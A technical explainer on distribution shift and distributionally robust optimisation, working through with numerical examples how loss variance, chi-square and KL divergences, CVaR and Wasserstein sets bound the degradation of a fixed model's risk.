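# Low-variance models and distribution shift: the variance arguments of distributionally robust optimisation

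## What the claim says and which variance it means

Machine-learning models are trained on one set of data and used on another. When the two differ, which researchers call distribution shift, most models perform worse. One recurring explanation is variance. A model whose errors are about the same size on every example, or one that learned from less noisy signals, should lose less performance when the data change. Much of the support for this claim comes from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a branch of optimisation that looks for decisions that hold up across a set of possible data distributions instead of a single one. How well DRO supports the claim depends on which variance is meant.

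Suppose two models both have an average loss of 0.10, where the loss measures how wrong a model is on one example. Model A has a loss of 0.10 on every example. Model B has a loss of 1 on a tenth of the examples and 0 on the rest. If the examples that model B gets wrong grow from a tenth of the data to a fifth, model A still averages 0.10, but model B averages 0.20. Model B's average rises only because the data contains more of these examples, since neither the model nor any single example has changed.

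If the hard tenth instead shrinks to a twentieth, B's average falls to 0.05 and B is the better model. The earlier shift hurts B because it adds weight to exactly the examples on which B fails. If more examples come from the countryside, but rural examples are hard just as often as urban ones, B stays at 0.10. Unevenness makes a model vulnerable to some changes in the mix but does not cause harm by itself.

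### Risk, shift and the size of a shift

Write $P$ for the source distribution, which produced the training data, and $Q$ for the target distribution, which the model meets in deployment. An example $z$ is an input $x$ together with its label $y$, and $\ell(\theta,z)$ is the loss on it of a model with parameters $\theta$. The risk of the model is its expected loss. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, define it for the source as

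$$R_P(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,Z)],$$

and the target risk $R_Q(\theta)$ is the same expectation under $Q$. Degradation is the difference $R_Q(\theta)-R_P(\theta)$ for one and the same model. In the example it is 0 for A and 0.10 for B.

Nobody knows $P$ exactly, so ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on a sample from it. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, point out that the usual check on ERM shares its main assumption, that training and test data come from the same distribution. The check splits the data at random, so it cannot show what a shift would do.

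The density ratio $w=dQ/dP$ is the factor by which a shift changes each example's frequency. When the hard examples go from a tenth of the data to a fifth, $w$ is 2 on them and $0.8/0.9\approx 0.89$ on the others. The average of $w$ under the source is always 1. Averaging the source losses weighted by $w$ gives the target risk, $R_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]$, which for model B is $0.1\times 2\times 1=0.20$.

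Two summaries of $w$ measure how large a shift is. The chi-square divergence is the source-average of the squared departure of $w$ from 1, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the target-average of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\log w].$$

In the example, chi-square is $0.1\times 1^2+0.9\times(1/9)^2\approx 0.111$ and KL is about 0.044. The gap is much larger when a rare group becomes common. If a group's share grows from one in a thousand to one in ten, KL rises only to about 0.37, but chi-square rises to about 9.8 because it squares the hundredfold increase.

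Definitions of the chi-square divergence differ by a factor of two. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) uses the full value, as do the formulas here. Duchi and Namkoong use half of it, so a radius from their paper must be doubled to fit these formulas. Both divergences are infinite if the target contains examples that had zero probability under the source.

### Four ways for data to change

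The simplest distribution shift is a change in the shares of groups. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. One possible reason is that Maryland has a larger share of people from the demographic groups for which the model was already less accurate in West Virginia. That would be the same situation as with model B.

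Covariate shift usually means that the inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the images differ in brightness and contrast.

The relation between input and label can also change, which is called concept shift. Duan and colleagues describe a large American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. The training data came from customers who first bought between January and September 2012, when no offer exceeded a 20% discount. In October 2012 the company launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion. Large discounts by email were associated with a higher chance of losing the customer before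 the promotion, but with a lower chance among the later customers. A neural network's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen lost customer above a randomly chosen loyal one) fell from 0.729 to 0.676, and a tree-based model's fell from 0.736 to 0.686. The promotion also brought in a different kind of customer, so these drops combine concept shift and covariate shift in unknown proportions.

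Finally, the target may contain inputs that the training data didn't cover. A system that learned to predict traffic on intersecting city streets may have to work on a long, straight, fast road. The night-time camera is another example if its training set had no night images.

The density ratio $w$ applies to pairs of input and label, so it treats these changes more alike than one might expect. Suppose 30% of customers with large discounts used to leave and now 15% do. The pair "large discount, left" is now half as common, so $w$ is 0.5 on it. Reweighting works here because the label is partly random given the input, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) assumes. If each input had a single fixed label and that label flipped, the new pair would have had zero probability under the source, and no reweighting of old examples could produce it. The same problem arises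 with inputs that never occur in the source. In these cases, a model's losses on source examples contain no direct information about its losses on the new ones.

Cai and colleagues estimate how much of a degradation each change accounts for by comparing the two populations on the inputs they share. Their method first moves from the source inputs to the shared inputs, keeping the source's relation between input and label. It then switches to the target's relation, and finally moves from the shared inputs to the full set of target inputs. The changes in performance at the three steps add up to the total degradation. A large drop at the first step suggests reweighting the old data, one at the second suggests collecting new labels or better input features, and one at the third suggests collecting data on the unfamiliar cases. They concede that the border between the first step and the third is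 somewhat arbitrary.

### Four variances

Loss variance is the variance of one fixed model's loss across examples from the source. It is 0 for model A and $0.1\times 0.9=0.09$ for model B. The best-known argument for the claim is an inequality that bounds how much a fixed model can degrade, using its loss variance and the size of the shift, measured by chi-square divergence.

Between-group variance measures how much the model's average loss differs across groups or environments. Suppose model B serves two towns of equal size. If it fails on a tenth of the examples in each, the between-group variance is 0 and the loss variance is 0.09. If the same number of failures all occur in one town, the average losses are 0.20 and 0, so the between-group variance is 0.01, but the loss variance is still 0.09. A method in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) penalises between-group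 variance during training. Reducing it to zero protects against a change in the relative size of the towns, but not against hard cases becoming more common in both.

Training-run variance is the amount by which predictions differ between models when the same training is repeated on a new sample or with a new random seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. One test picture was classified correctly in 36% of the runs and incorrectly in the others. Yet Jordan estimates that the networks' accuracy on the underlying distribution had a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points between runs. In a further experiment with 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this standard deviation was 0.034 points on the source distribution and 0.257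 on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the same kinds of object. This experiment shows that disagreement between runs grows under a shift, but not that a training recipe with less disagreement would degrade less. A recipe that returned model B every time would have no training-run variance but would keep all of B's exposure to the hard tenth.

Signal variance is noise in the labels, loss values or gradients that a model learns from. If a blurred picture is a dog with probability 0.7, its training label is a single draw, "dog" or "not dog", with variance $0.7\times 0.3=0.21$. A label that gave the probability 0.7 would have no such noise. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) prove that, for any fixed predictor, replacing drawn labels with their probabilities leaves the expected training objective unchanged and never raises its variance.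 The variance falls unless the predictor's loss is the same for every label that the input could have. A recent review, *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), still explains the benefit of such soft labels in this way. But the theorem is about estimating source risk from a finite sample and does not involve a target distribution.

A result about one of these variances therefore does not carry over to another without further argument. Even if low loss variance limits degradation and soft labels lower signal variance, it does not follow that soft labels limit degradation. That would require showing that models trained on soft labels have more even losses, or linking the labels to the target risk in some other way.

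### Small degradation is not low risk

A model C with a loss of 0.50 on every example has zero loss variance, and no reweighting of the examples can make it degrade. But it is much worse than model B, and remains worse until half of all examples are hard. Someone choosing the model with the smallest degradation would rate C and A equally.

A method that makes risks equal can do so by raising the low ones. The Risk Extrapolation paper warns that its method cannot distinguish underfitting from inherent noise in the data, and so can force equally bad predictions everywhere.

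*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) gives a measured example from self-driving cars. It compares models that predict the paths of road users, including a naive baseline that sees neither the map nor the other traffic. One test held out the scenes with the most irrelevant bystanders and masked those bystanders. The naive model's error in final position rose from 11.36 to 12.76 metres, or 12%, while the error of Wayformer, a much stronger model, rose from 2.43 to 2.94 metres, or 21%. The naive model looks more robust in percentage terms, but its error grew by 1.39 metres against Wayformer's 0.52, and was still more than four times as large after the shift. Each model had a single training run per test, so small gaps in these results deserve caution, but this gap is not small. Because a weak predictor has "little to lose", Navarro and colleagues score quality and stability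 separately.

Other papers use similar pairs of measures. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) reports both the relative degradation of a forecast under its worst sensor fault and the absolute error, since a low error under a fault may only reflect a low error without one. For image classifiers, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) applies two tests to any technique meant to improve robustness. Under the shift, the model should do better than its ordinary accuracy would predict, and better than the same model without the technique. A technique that lowers ordinary accuracy can pass the first test and fail the second. Few of the models in that study passed both, and none did so by a wide margin.

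A third quantity sometimes goes by a confusingly similar name. The "generalization error" of Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, is the target risk minus the lowest risk that any available model could reach on the target. With $J_P$ and $J_Q$ for the lowest reachable risks under source and target,

$$R_Q-J_Q=(R_Q-R_P)+(R_P-J_P)+(J_P-J_Q).$$

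Degradation is only the first of the three terms on the right. The second is how far the model already fell short of the best model on the source distribution, and the third is negative when the target task is inherently harder than the source task. So even the best model for the target may have degraded, if the target task is harder.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

DRO replaces the single distribution of ordinary training with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the set of distributions against which it protects. Kuhn and colleagues, who call it the ambiguity set, trace the approach to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. For a model with parameters $\theta$ the problem is

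$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ R_Q(\theta).$$

The inner step finds the distribution in the set on which a given model has the highest expected loss, and the outer step picks the model for which that loss is lowest. If the set contains only the empirical distribution of the training sample, this is the same as ERM.

Suppose the set allows the share of hard examples to range from 5% to 20%. The worst-case risks are then 0.10 for model A, 0.20 for B and 0.50 for C, so DRO selects A, whereas A and B tie under ERM. Without A, DRO would select B over C, even though B degrades and C does not. This is because DRO minimises the level of the worst-case risk, so it does not favour a bad model for being equally bad across the set.

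The protection depends on which distributions the set contains. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider hidden subpopulations, unknown changes in the inputs and effects of time. Group DRO uses all mixtures of named groups. Another common choice is a ball, which contains every distribution within some radius of the training data. A ball in chi-square or KL divergence around a training sample contains only reweightings of the examples in that sample, so it excludes unseen inputs. A ball in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move from one example to another, can include them. Li and colleagues point out that a ball with a small radius may leave out the distribution the model later encounters, while a large one makes the model conservative by guarding against shifts that never occur.

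## How loss variance limits the harm a shift can do to a fixed model

A trained model's loss on any given example is fixed, so a distribution shift can change its risk only by changing how often each example occurs. If the target contains nothing that was impossible under the source, the density ratio $w$ fully describes this change and gives an exact formula for the model's degradation. An upper bound in terms of loss variance follows from that formula in one step.

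### From the density ratio to the bound

The target risk is the source-average of $w\ell$, so the degradation is

$$R_Q-R_P=\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)\,\ell].$$

Since $w$ averages 1 under the source, $w-1$ averages 0. Subtracting the constant $R_P$ from the loss therefore makes no difference:

$$R_Q-R_P=\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)(\ell-R_P)]=\mathrm{Cov}_P(w,\ell).$$

The degradation is the covariance between how much more common an example becomes and how badly the model does on it. Any covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations (sd, the square root of the variance). The sd of $w$ is the square root of the chi-square divergence, by the definition of that divergence. Hence

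$$R_Q-R_P=\mathrm{corr}_P(w,\ell)\,\sqrt{\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)}\;\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell)\;\le\;\sqrt{\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

The last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which here amounts to the fact that a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Model B of the previous section, with a loss of 1 on a tenth of the examples and 0 on the rest, has an sd of 0.3. When the hard tenth grows to a fifth, root chi-square is 1/3. The correlation between $w$ and the loss is 1, because $w$ takes only two values and the higher one falls on the hard examples. Multiplying the sd, root chi-square and the correlation gives 0.10, which matches the degradation calculated directly earlier. When the hard tenth shrinks to a twentieth, the correlation is −1 and root chi-square is 1/6, so the risk falls by 0.05. If rural examples become more common but are no harder than urban ones, the correlation and the degradation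 are both 0.

Of the three factors, only the standard deviation of the loss depends on the model but not the shift, and a developer can estimate it from source data. The root chi-square depends only on the shift, and the correlation depends on both.

Kuhn and colleagues state the bound in the form used in DRO. For every distribution within chi-square divergence $r$ of the reference distribution, the expected loss is at most

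$$R_P+\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

The theorem holds for any radius and allows unbounded losses, but it is useless if the variance is infinite. The bound on degradation grows with the square root of the chi-square divergence, so even small shifts can do noticeable harm. A divergence of only 0.01 can raise the risk by a tenth of the loss's standard deviation. The bound also grows with the square root of the variance, so halving it requires cutting the variance to a quarter.

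If a group's share of the data goes from $p$ to $q$, and the distributions within the group and within the rest of the data stay the same, then root chi-square is $|q-p|/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For a group that starts at 10%, this is the size of the change in its share divided by 0.3.

### The worst shift of a given size

The bound becomes an equality when the correlation is 1, which requires $w$ to rise in a straight line with the loss. For a shift of chi-square size $r$, the weights are

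$$w^*(z)=1+\sqrt{r}\;\frac{\ell(z)-R_P}{\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell)}.$$

Examples with average loss keep their frequency. At $r=0.01$, an example whose loss is one standard deviation above the average becomes 10% more common, and an example whose loss is one standard deviation below it becomes 10% less common.

No example can have a negative frequency, however, so this shift exists only if $w^*$ is at least 0 on the example with the lowest loss $\ell_{\min}$:

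$$\sqrt{r}\,\,(R_P-\ell_{\min})\le \mathrm{sd}_P(\ell).$$

Duchi and Namkoong derive the same condition for a finite sample and describe it as having enough variance in the losses. When the condition fails, the true worst case is below the bound, and they prove that the gap is at most $r$ times the range of the loss. For losses between 0 and 1 and $r=0.01$, the bound on degradation is 0.1 standard deviations of the loss, and the true worst case is at most 0.01 lower. When they apply the result, they shrink the radius as the sample grows, which suits sampling error better than a lasting shift.

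Comparing two models that both have a mean loss of 0.50 and an sd of 0.15 shows when the condition matters. Model F has a loss of 0.45 on nine tenths of the examples but does very badly on the remaining tenth, with a loss of 0.95. Model G has a loss of 0.55 on nine tenths but does very well on the remaining tenth, with a loss of 0.05.

For model F, the bound is exact until root chi-square reaches 3, when the target consists entirely of F's bad examples. For model G, it is exact only up to 1/3, when the target no longer contains the tenth of examples on which G does well. G's risk is then 0.55, and no further reweighting can raise it. At a root chi-square of 1, the bound is 0.65 for both models, but only F's risk can reach it.

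Unusually low losses add as much to variance as unusually high ones. Counting both equally is correct for small shifts, since a model's average loss also rises when its easiest examples become rarer. For larger shifts, it overstates the danger to a model like G, whose variance comes mostly from unusually low losses.

### When the lower-variance model overtakes

The bound gives a precise meaning to the idea that a slightly worse but more even model may be the better choice. Suppose model D has a mean loss of 0.30 and an sd of 0.40, while model E has a mean of 0.33 and an sd of 0.20. Without a shift, D is better by 0.03. Their worst-case risks at chi-square radius $r$ are

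$$0.30+0.40\sqrt{r}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.33+0.20\sqrt{r}.$$

The two worst-case risks are equal at $\sqrt r=0.15$, where both are 0.36, and E has the lower one at any larger radius. A group that grows from 10% to 14.5% of the data produces a shift of size $\sqrt r=0.15$. If no loss is negative, both formulas are exact at this radius, because 0.15 times each model's mean loss is less than its standard deviation.

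Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe decisions in general in the same way. Each decision has a starting point, which is its expected loss without a shift, and a slope, which is how fast its worst-case loss rises as the shift grows. They argue that the slope deserves as much attention as the starting point, and that someone may reasonably accept a higher expected loss for a much lower slope.

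The same shift can be the worst one for both D and E. Suppose D has a loss of 1.50 on a tenth of the examples and about 0.17 on the rest, while E has a loss of 0.93 on the same tenth and about 0.26 on the rest. These losses give the means and standard deviations above. As the share of examples in the first group grows from 10%, D loses its lead, and at 14.5% both models average 0.36. Losses above 1 are common for measures such as log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer.

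In general, though, the worst shift for D need not be the worst for E, so the crossing of the worst cases does not say when the models themselves change places. Applying the covariance identity to both models and subtracting gives

$$R_Q(D)-R_Q(E)=-0.03+\mathrm{Cov}_P(w,\;\ell_D-\ell_E).$$

The ranking therefore cannot reverse unless root chi-square reaches 0.03 divided by the sd of the difference between the two losses. If the same examples are hard for both models and their losses are perfectly correlated, this sd is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.15 again. If their losses are uncorrelated, the sd is about 0.45 and the threshold falls to 0.067, which a group reaches by growing from 10% to only 12%. A developer who has both models' losses on the same source examples can compute this sd directly, and it is more useful for choosing between the models than their separate variances. Even a large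 enough shift reverses the ranking only if it puts more weight on examples where D does worse than E. A shift in the opposite direction increases D's lead.

### Each uncertainty set has its own measure of spread

Standard deviation appears in the bound because chi-square divergence measures the shift. Other uncertainty sets lead to other measures of spread. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, use that name for the rate at which the worst-case expected loss rises as an uncertainty set grows from nothing. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the worst-case expected loss over a set of size $\varepsilon$, the worst-case sensitivity is

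$$S=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{V(\varepsilon)-R_P}{g(\varepsilon)},$$

where $g(\varepsilon)$ is $\sqrt\varepsilon$ for smooth divergences such as chi-square and KL, and $\varepsilon$ for the other sets they study. Under mild conditions they prove that $S$ always behaves like a measure of spread. It is zero only when the loss is constant, it doubles when all losses double, and it stays the same when every loss rises by the same amount.

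| Uncertainty set | Measure of spread | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ball in chi-square, KL or another smooth divergence | Standard deviation of the loss | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Small ball in total variation | Half the distance from lowest to highest loss | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Source mixed with a little of its own worst tenth | Average of the worst tenth minus the overall average | 0.45 | 0.05 |
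| Density ratio at most slightly above 1 | Overall average minus the lowest loss | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Small Wasserstein ball | Steepest rise in loss per unit of change in the input | depends on the inputs | depends on the inputs |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the sizes of the sets are in different units. Models F and G tie in the first two rows, and their ranking reverses between the third and the fourth.

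**Smooth divergences.** Near $w=1$, almost every smooth divergence has the same shape as chi-square, up to a constant factor. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses, the worst case over a small ball is therefore the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, plus terms that become negligible as the radius shrinks. KL has a different constant, which makes the leading terms $R_P+\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}$. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (2013) used such an expansion for KL because the worst-case problem was hard to solve directly for the systems it studied.

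**Total variation** distance adds up the absolute changes in probability. The worst small shift moves probability from the example with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. The losses in between don't affect the harm, so a single extreme example can determine it.

**Tail averages.** Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it as the worst case when no example may become more than $1/\alpha$ times as common. With $\alpha=0.1$, the worst shift makes the hardest tenth ten times as common, so that it fills the whole target. They also give an equivalent form that avoids a search over distributions:

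$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)\big]\right\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the loss at which the worst fraction $\alpha$ begins, and the second term adds the average excess over $\eta$ within that fraction. CVaR is 0.95 for model F and 0.55 for model G, a difference that variance does not show.

Variance still limits CVaR. If $w$ never exceeds $1/\alpha$, then the average of $w^2$ is at most $1/\alpha$, so the chi-square divergence is at most $1/\alpha-1$. The earlier bound then gives

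$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le R_P+\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell),$$

an inequality that Gotoh and colleagues prove by another route in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*. The worst tenth can therefore average at most three sds above the mean. Model F reaches this limit exactly, while G stays 0.40 below it.

**A cap just above 1** means that no example may become more than, say, 1% more common. The worst shift then removes the examples with the lowest losses and spreads their probability over all the others, so the sensitivity depends only on how far the lowest loss lies below the average. By this measure G looks far more fragile than F, even though G's loss is never above 0.55. Gotoh and colleagues warn that reducing this kind of sensitivity can lengthen the tail of high losses, which makes this set of shifts a poor choice when large losses are possible. CVaR imposes the same kind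 of cap, but a cap of 10 lets a shift make the worst tenth of examples the whole of the data, while a cap slightly above 1 lets it remove only a few of the best.

**Wasserstein balls** describe shifts that move inputs instead of reweighting them. Kuhn and colleagues bound the worst case by the mean loss plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss. Suppose a loss rises steadily from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 10. Its sd is 0.29 if the inputs are evenly spread, but moving every input by 0.1 raises the average by at most 0.01. Suppose another loss is 0.5 at every source example and jumps to 1 at a distance of 0.1 from each. Its variance on the source is zero, yet the same small movement can raise its average by 0.5. Low loss variance therefore gives no protection against small changes in the inputs. Kuhn and colleagues also note that computing the steepest slope exactly is intractable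 in general, even for some simple convex losses.

Wasserstein sensitivity can also fail to distinguish between the available choices. In a stock-ordering problem, Gotoh and colleagues (2026) find that it is the same for every order quantity between the smallest and largest demand in the data, so it cannot be used to choose among them.

They conclude that people should choose an uncertainty set to suit the kind of spread they need to control. A decision that is robust by one measure can be fragile by another, and DRO with an unsuitable set can even produce a decision that is less robust by that other measure than the one from ordinary optimisation. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to models that keep a probability distribution over their own parameters. It separates sensitivity to errors in that distribution from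 sensitivity to errors in the predicted data, so a single number may not show which kind of error causes the fragility.

### A limit on the worst case is not a forecast

The bound is reached only when a shift concentrates as efficiently as possible on the examples with high loss, and there is no particular reason to expect real shifts to do so. Suppose model D's average loss is 0.40 within a group that makes up a tenth of the data, and about 0.29 outside it. If the group's share doubles, D's risk rises by 0.011. The bound for a shift of that size is 0.133, twelve times as much. Most of D's loss variance comes from differences between examples within the group and between examples outside it, and changing the group's share doesn't affect those differences. For shifts that change only the group's share, the between-group variance could replace the loss variance in the bound, which would then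 give the correct increase of 0.011. Estimating the expected drift when a shift has no preferred direction is a separate problem that requires assumptions about typical shifts.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, tested a bound of this type against simulated shifts. Their bound uses the mean, variance and maximum of a fixed model's loss, and requires no access to the model's internals. They drew 100,000 random changes in the class shares of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and of a collection of Yelp reviews. Some changes reduced or removed existing classes, and others added classes the model had never seen. The bound held, but there was a clear gap between it and the measured losses. They explain the gap by noting that random draws may miss the worst case and that the bound covers every shift of a given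 size, including many that no change in class shares could produce.

To forecast harm with the bound, one would also need to know the size of the coming shift. Weber and colleagues call estimating such divergences from realistic data largely an open problem, even with unlabelled examples from the target. It is more practical to use the bound in reverse, as in the comparison of D and E, to work out how large a shift would have to be to change the choice of model.

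### Examples that the source could not produce

Chi-square divergence is infinite if any part of the target was impossible under the source, so the bound then gives no finite limit. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the source leaves the relation between input and label completely arbitrary for inputs it never produces.

Weber and colleagues avoid the infinity by measuring shifts with the Hellinger distance $h$, which compares the square roots of the two probability densities and never exceeds 1. Write $M$ for the highest possible loss and $a=h^2(2-h^2)$. For shifts that are not too large, their bound on the target risk is then equivalent to

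$$R_P+2\sqrt{a(1-a)}\;\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell)+a\left[M-R_P-\frac{\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}{M-R_P}\right].$$

If some of the target's examples are new and the rest look exactly like the source, $a$ is the share that is new. For a model with zero loss variance, the bound reduces to $R_P+a(M-R_P)$, which is the risk if every new example has the maximum loss.

Weber and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. In training, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and the model had to tell the two groups apart. It did this perfectly but relied on colour, so it failed when the colours were swapped. Its loss was 0 on every source example, so its loss variance was also 0. If a tenth of the target examples have swapped colours and the model gets them all wrong, its error rises from 0 to 10%, which is exactly the bound. They found their bounds quite tight in this experiment.

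Since their bound rises with the variance, they infer that "low-variance models exhibit better generalization properties". This describes the guarantee fairly for models with the same mean loss. But low variance can guarantee little about new inputs. In the coloured digits example, the model had the lowest possible variance, and all of its degradation came from the term that assumes the maximum loss.

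### Large shifts and rare, very high losses

The chi-square inequality holds for large shifts, even where it is loose. The corresponding formula for KL is only an approximation and can underestimate the rise in risk. When model B's hard tenth grows to a fifth, the KL divergence is 0.044 and the formula gives a rise of 0.089, slightly below the true 0.10. The error is much larger for a model that fails only on a group making up one in a thousand examples. If that group grows to a tenth of the data, the model's risk rises by 0.099, but the KL formula gives 0.027.

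KL divergence can stay small even when a shift makes a very rare event much more common. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) gives the inequality $\mathrm{KL}\le\log(1+\chi^2)$ and notes that no bound in the other direction is possible. Knowing only that a shift is small in KL is therefore not enough to use the chi-square bound safely.

Heavy tails, meaning rare but extremely high losses, make this worse. Suppose a model's loss is 1,000 on one example in a million and 0 on all the others. Its variance is about 1. A shift with a KL divergence of just 0.01 can raise the average loss by about 1.57 by making the bad example more common, while the formula gives 0.14. If losses have no upper limit and their probabilities fall off only as a power of their size, the worst-case average loss over any KL ball is infinite, even when the variance is finite. Kuhn and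 colleagues call bounded losses a restrictive but necessary condition for their general expansion. They allow exceptions, such as normally distributed losses, for which the KL formula is exact at every radius.

The variance is also hard to estimate in such cases. A sample of 10,000 examples has a 99% chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure. The model's measured loss variance would then be zero.

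### For accuracy, variance adds nothing

Many comparisons of classifiers use the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the error rate is $p$, then $\ell^2=\ell$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^2]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]^2=p-p^2=p(1-p).$$

Under zero-one loss, every classifier with 90% accuracy has a loss variance of 0.09, whichever examples it gets wrong. Among classifiers with error rates below one half, lower variance always means higher accuracy, so a developer who already knows the accuracies learns nothing more from comparing the variances.

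Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove a more general result. For every divergence in the family that includes chi-square and KL, the worst-case 0-1 risk over a ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rate, until the worst case reaches 100% error. All mistakes have the same loss, so the worst shift makes them all more common by the same factor, and for a given ball the worst-case risk depends only on the ordinary error rate. For example, at a root chi-square of 1/3, an error rate of 10% can grow to 20%, and one of 5% to about 12%. Hu and colleagues conclude that a developer who tunes a classifier's settings by its worst-case 0-1 risk will end up with the settings that minimise ordinary error.

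Other losses do distinguish between equally accurate classifiers, but the distinction may have little to do with accuracy under a shift. Suppose two classifiers choose between two labels and make the same mistakes, on 10% of the examples. One always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.6, and the other gives it 0.99. Under the log loss, the first has a mean of 0.55 and an sd of 0.12, while the second has a mean of 0.47 and an sd of 1.38. If a shift makes the mistakes more common, the first classifier has the lower mean log loss once the error rate reaches 12%. But the two choose the same label on every example, so their accuracy is identical under any shift. The first has lower variance only because it states less confidence, which is valuable only if later decisions use the probabilities.

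Hu and colleagues trace part of the problem to uncertainty sets that let each example's frequency change independently. They propose restricting the sets with assumptions about the structure of the shift. In the earlier example of two towns of equal size, suppose only the towns' shares can change. A classifier with a 10% error rate in each town then has a worst-case error of 10%. A classifier with the same overall accuracy that makes all its mistakes in one town has the same loss variance, but its worst-case error is 20%.

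## Random shifts: loss variance as the size of typical drift

The worst-case bound describes a shift that puts extra weight on exactly the examples with the highest losses. Many shifts do not systematically favour those examples. Small accidents, such as which customers happened to see an advertisement or which patients a nearby clinic referred, make some kinds of example slightly more common and others slightly rarer. If a shift is the sum of many such accidents, the standard deviation of a model's loss gives the size of the model's typical drift, not just an upper bound on it.

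### A central limit theorem for shifts

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Calibrated inference*, turned this idea into a random shift model. Divide all possible examples into $m$ pieces that are equally probable under the source. Give each piece a positive random weight $W_j$, independent of the others and with mean 1, then divide by the average weight $\bar W$ so that the probabilities still add up to 1:

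$$Q(\text{piece } j)=\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{W_j}{\bar W}.$$

The pieces consist of input-label pairs, so a shift can change the relation between input and label as well as the inputs. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, note that perturbing the source, the target or both gives the same result in the limit.

Suppose there are 100 pieces, and a separate coin toss sets each piece's weight to 1.5 or 0.5. Model B fails on a tenth of the examples, which make up ten of the pieces. Some of these ten become more common and others rarer, so the changes largely cancel, and B's risk typically moves by about 0.015 from its starting value of 0.10. Such a shift has a chi-square divergence of about 0.25, for which the worst-case bound allows a rise of 0.15. The coin tosses produce that rise only if all ten pieces B fails on get 1.5 and the other ninety get 0.5, which has a probability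 of one in $2^{100}$.

The general result follows from the covariance identity of the previous section. If $\ell_j$ is the average loss in piece $j$, the identity becomes

$$R_Q-R_P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{W_j}{\bar W}\,(\ell_j-R_P).$$

Apart from the shared divisor $\bar W$, this is a sum of many small independent terms, so a central limit theorem applies. For large $m$, the degradation is approximately normal:

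$$R_Q-R_P\;\approx\;N\!\left(0,\;\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)\right),\qquad \delta^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{m}.$$

In the coin example, $\delta=0.5/\sqrt{100}=0.05$. As with the loss, the average of any quantity with finite variance, such as age, income or the share of rural customers, moves by a random amount whose standard deviation is $\delta$ times that quantity's own standard deviation under the source. Because $\delta$ is the same for all of them, a developer can estimate it from inputs alone, before any target labels exist. If the averages of many unrelated inputs have typically moved by 0.05 of their standard deviations, beyond what sampling error explains, then $\delta$ is about 0.05 for the loss too.

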